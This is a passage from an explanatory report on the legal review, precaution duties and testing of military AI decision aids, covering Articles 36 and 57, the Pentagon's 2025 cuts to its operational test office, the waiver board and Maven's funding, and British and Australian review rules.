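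A legal review also can't replace validation, because lawyers need test results to judge how an aid will behave. Buchan argues that they may have to restrict an AI system if technical experts can't show that it is explainable, predictable and secure. When a state modifies a system it has already reviewed, Buchan would require a new review only if the change is material, such as turning software that defends the state's own networks into software that attacks an enemy's. A change in the state's legal obligations would also require one. Retraining the vehicle labeller wouldn't change its purpose but could greatly change its errors, so reviewers would need to see the new test results before deciding whether the retraining was material.

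### The duty of precaution in attack

Article 57 of the same treaty applies to each attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States isn't bound by this article, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions.

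Blanchard and Bruun explain that the law lets people use machines to inform these judgements, but not rely on them without limit. Article 57 sets no minimum confidence score. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A Patriot crew with one minute can do little, but planners considering a fixed building can usually ask for a new photograph.

Validation helps users meet this duty by identifying which outputs need further checking. A commander who knows that the labeller fails at the edges of woods, and who has a drone available, would find it hard to defend a strike there based on the label alone. If nobody has tested the aid, the commander doesn't know where extra checks are needed, which is a reason to check more. A headquarters that chooses to plan each strike in 14 seconds would also struggle to argue that it had no time to verify a fixed target such as a building.

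### American policy since 2025

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of new systems, and that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

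Estimates of the cut depend on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the order, while GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff received more programmes than they could handle, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract.

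Members of both armed services committees gave more of GAO's figures in an August letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, although GAO gives several reasons for the drop. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one fast-track route for buying weapons. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that route. These figures cover weapon systems in general, so they don't show how much testing of decision aids has changed.

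Congress has partly pushed back. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director of the test office to carry out the office's legal duties. The committee members wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement, and complained that it had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from the official website by 31 July. Section 904 does not require a test of any particular decision aid.

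The January strategy made it easier to skip tests. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of the manual on operational tests of AI, because the manual is department policy, not law.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record is a formal programme with its own long-term funding, and the memo says the change will provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government. That funding could pay for repeated tests as well as new features, but it could also make the system harder to withdraw if later tests go badly.

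The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations on test policy that GAO made in December 2025, partly agreed with five and rejected one. But according to the committee members' letter, the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August.

### Britain and Australia

British rules make weak evidence a stronger reason to stop a project. Under JSP 936, a project must not adopt AI if the evidence is too uncertain, whereas the American strategy lists testing among possible blockers. Britain is also bound by Article 36. Buchan quotes the defence ministry's policy that "any change" in a system's use or capability will lead to further legal review. Taken literally, this would cover an update that let the vehicle labeller recognise a new type of tank.

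Australia plans to review autonomous weapons at every stage from first idea to service use, but this guidance may not apply to an aid that leaves the decision to a person. States usually keep their legal reviews secret, so outsiders can compare the British, Australian and American rules but can't tell how strictly each country applies them.
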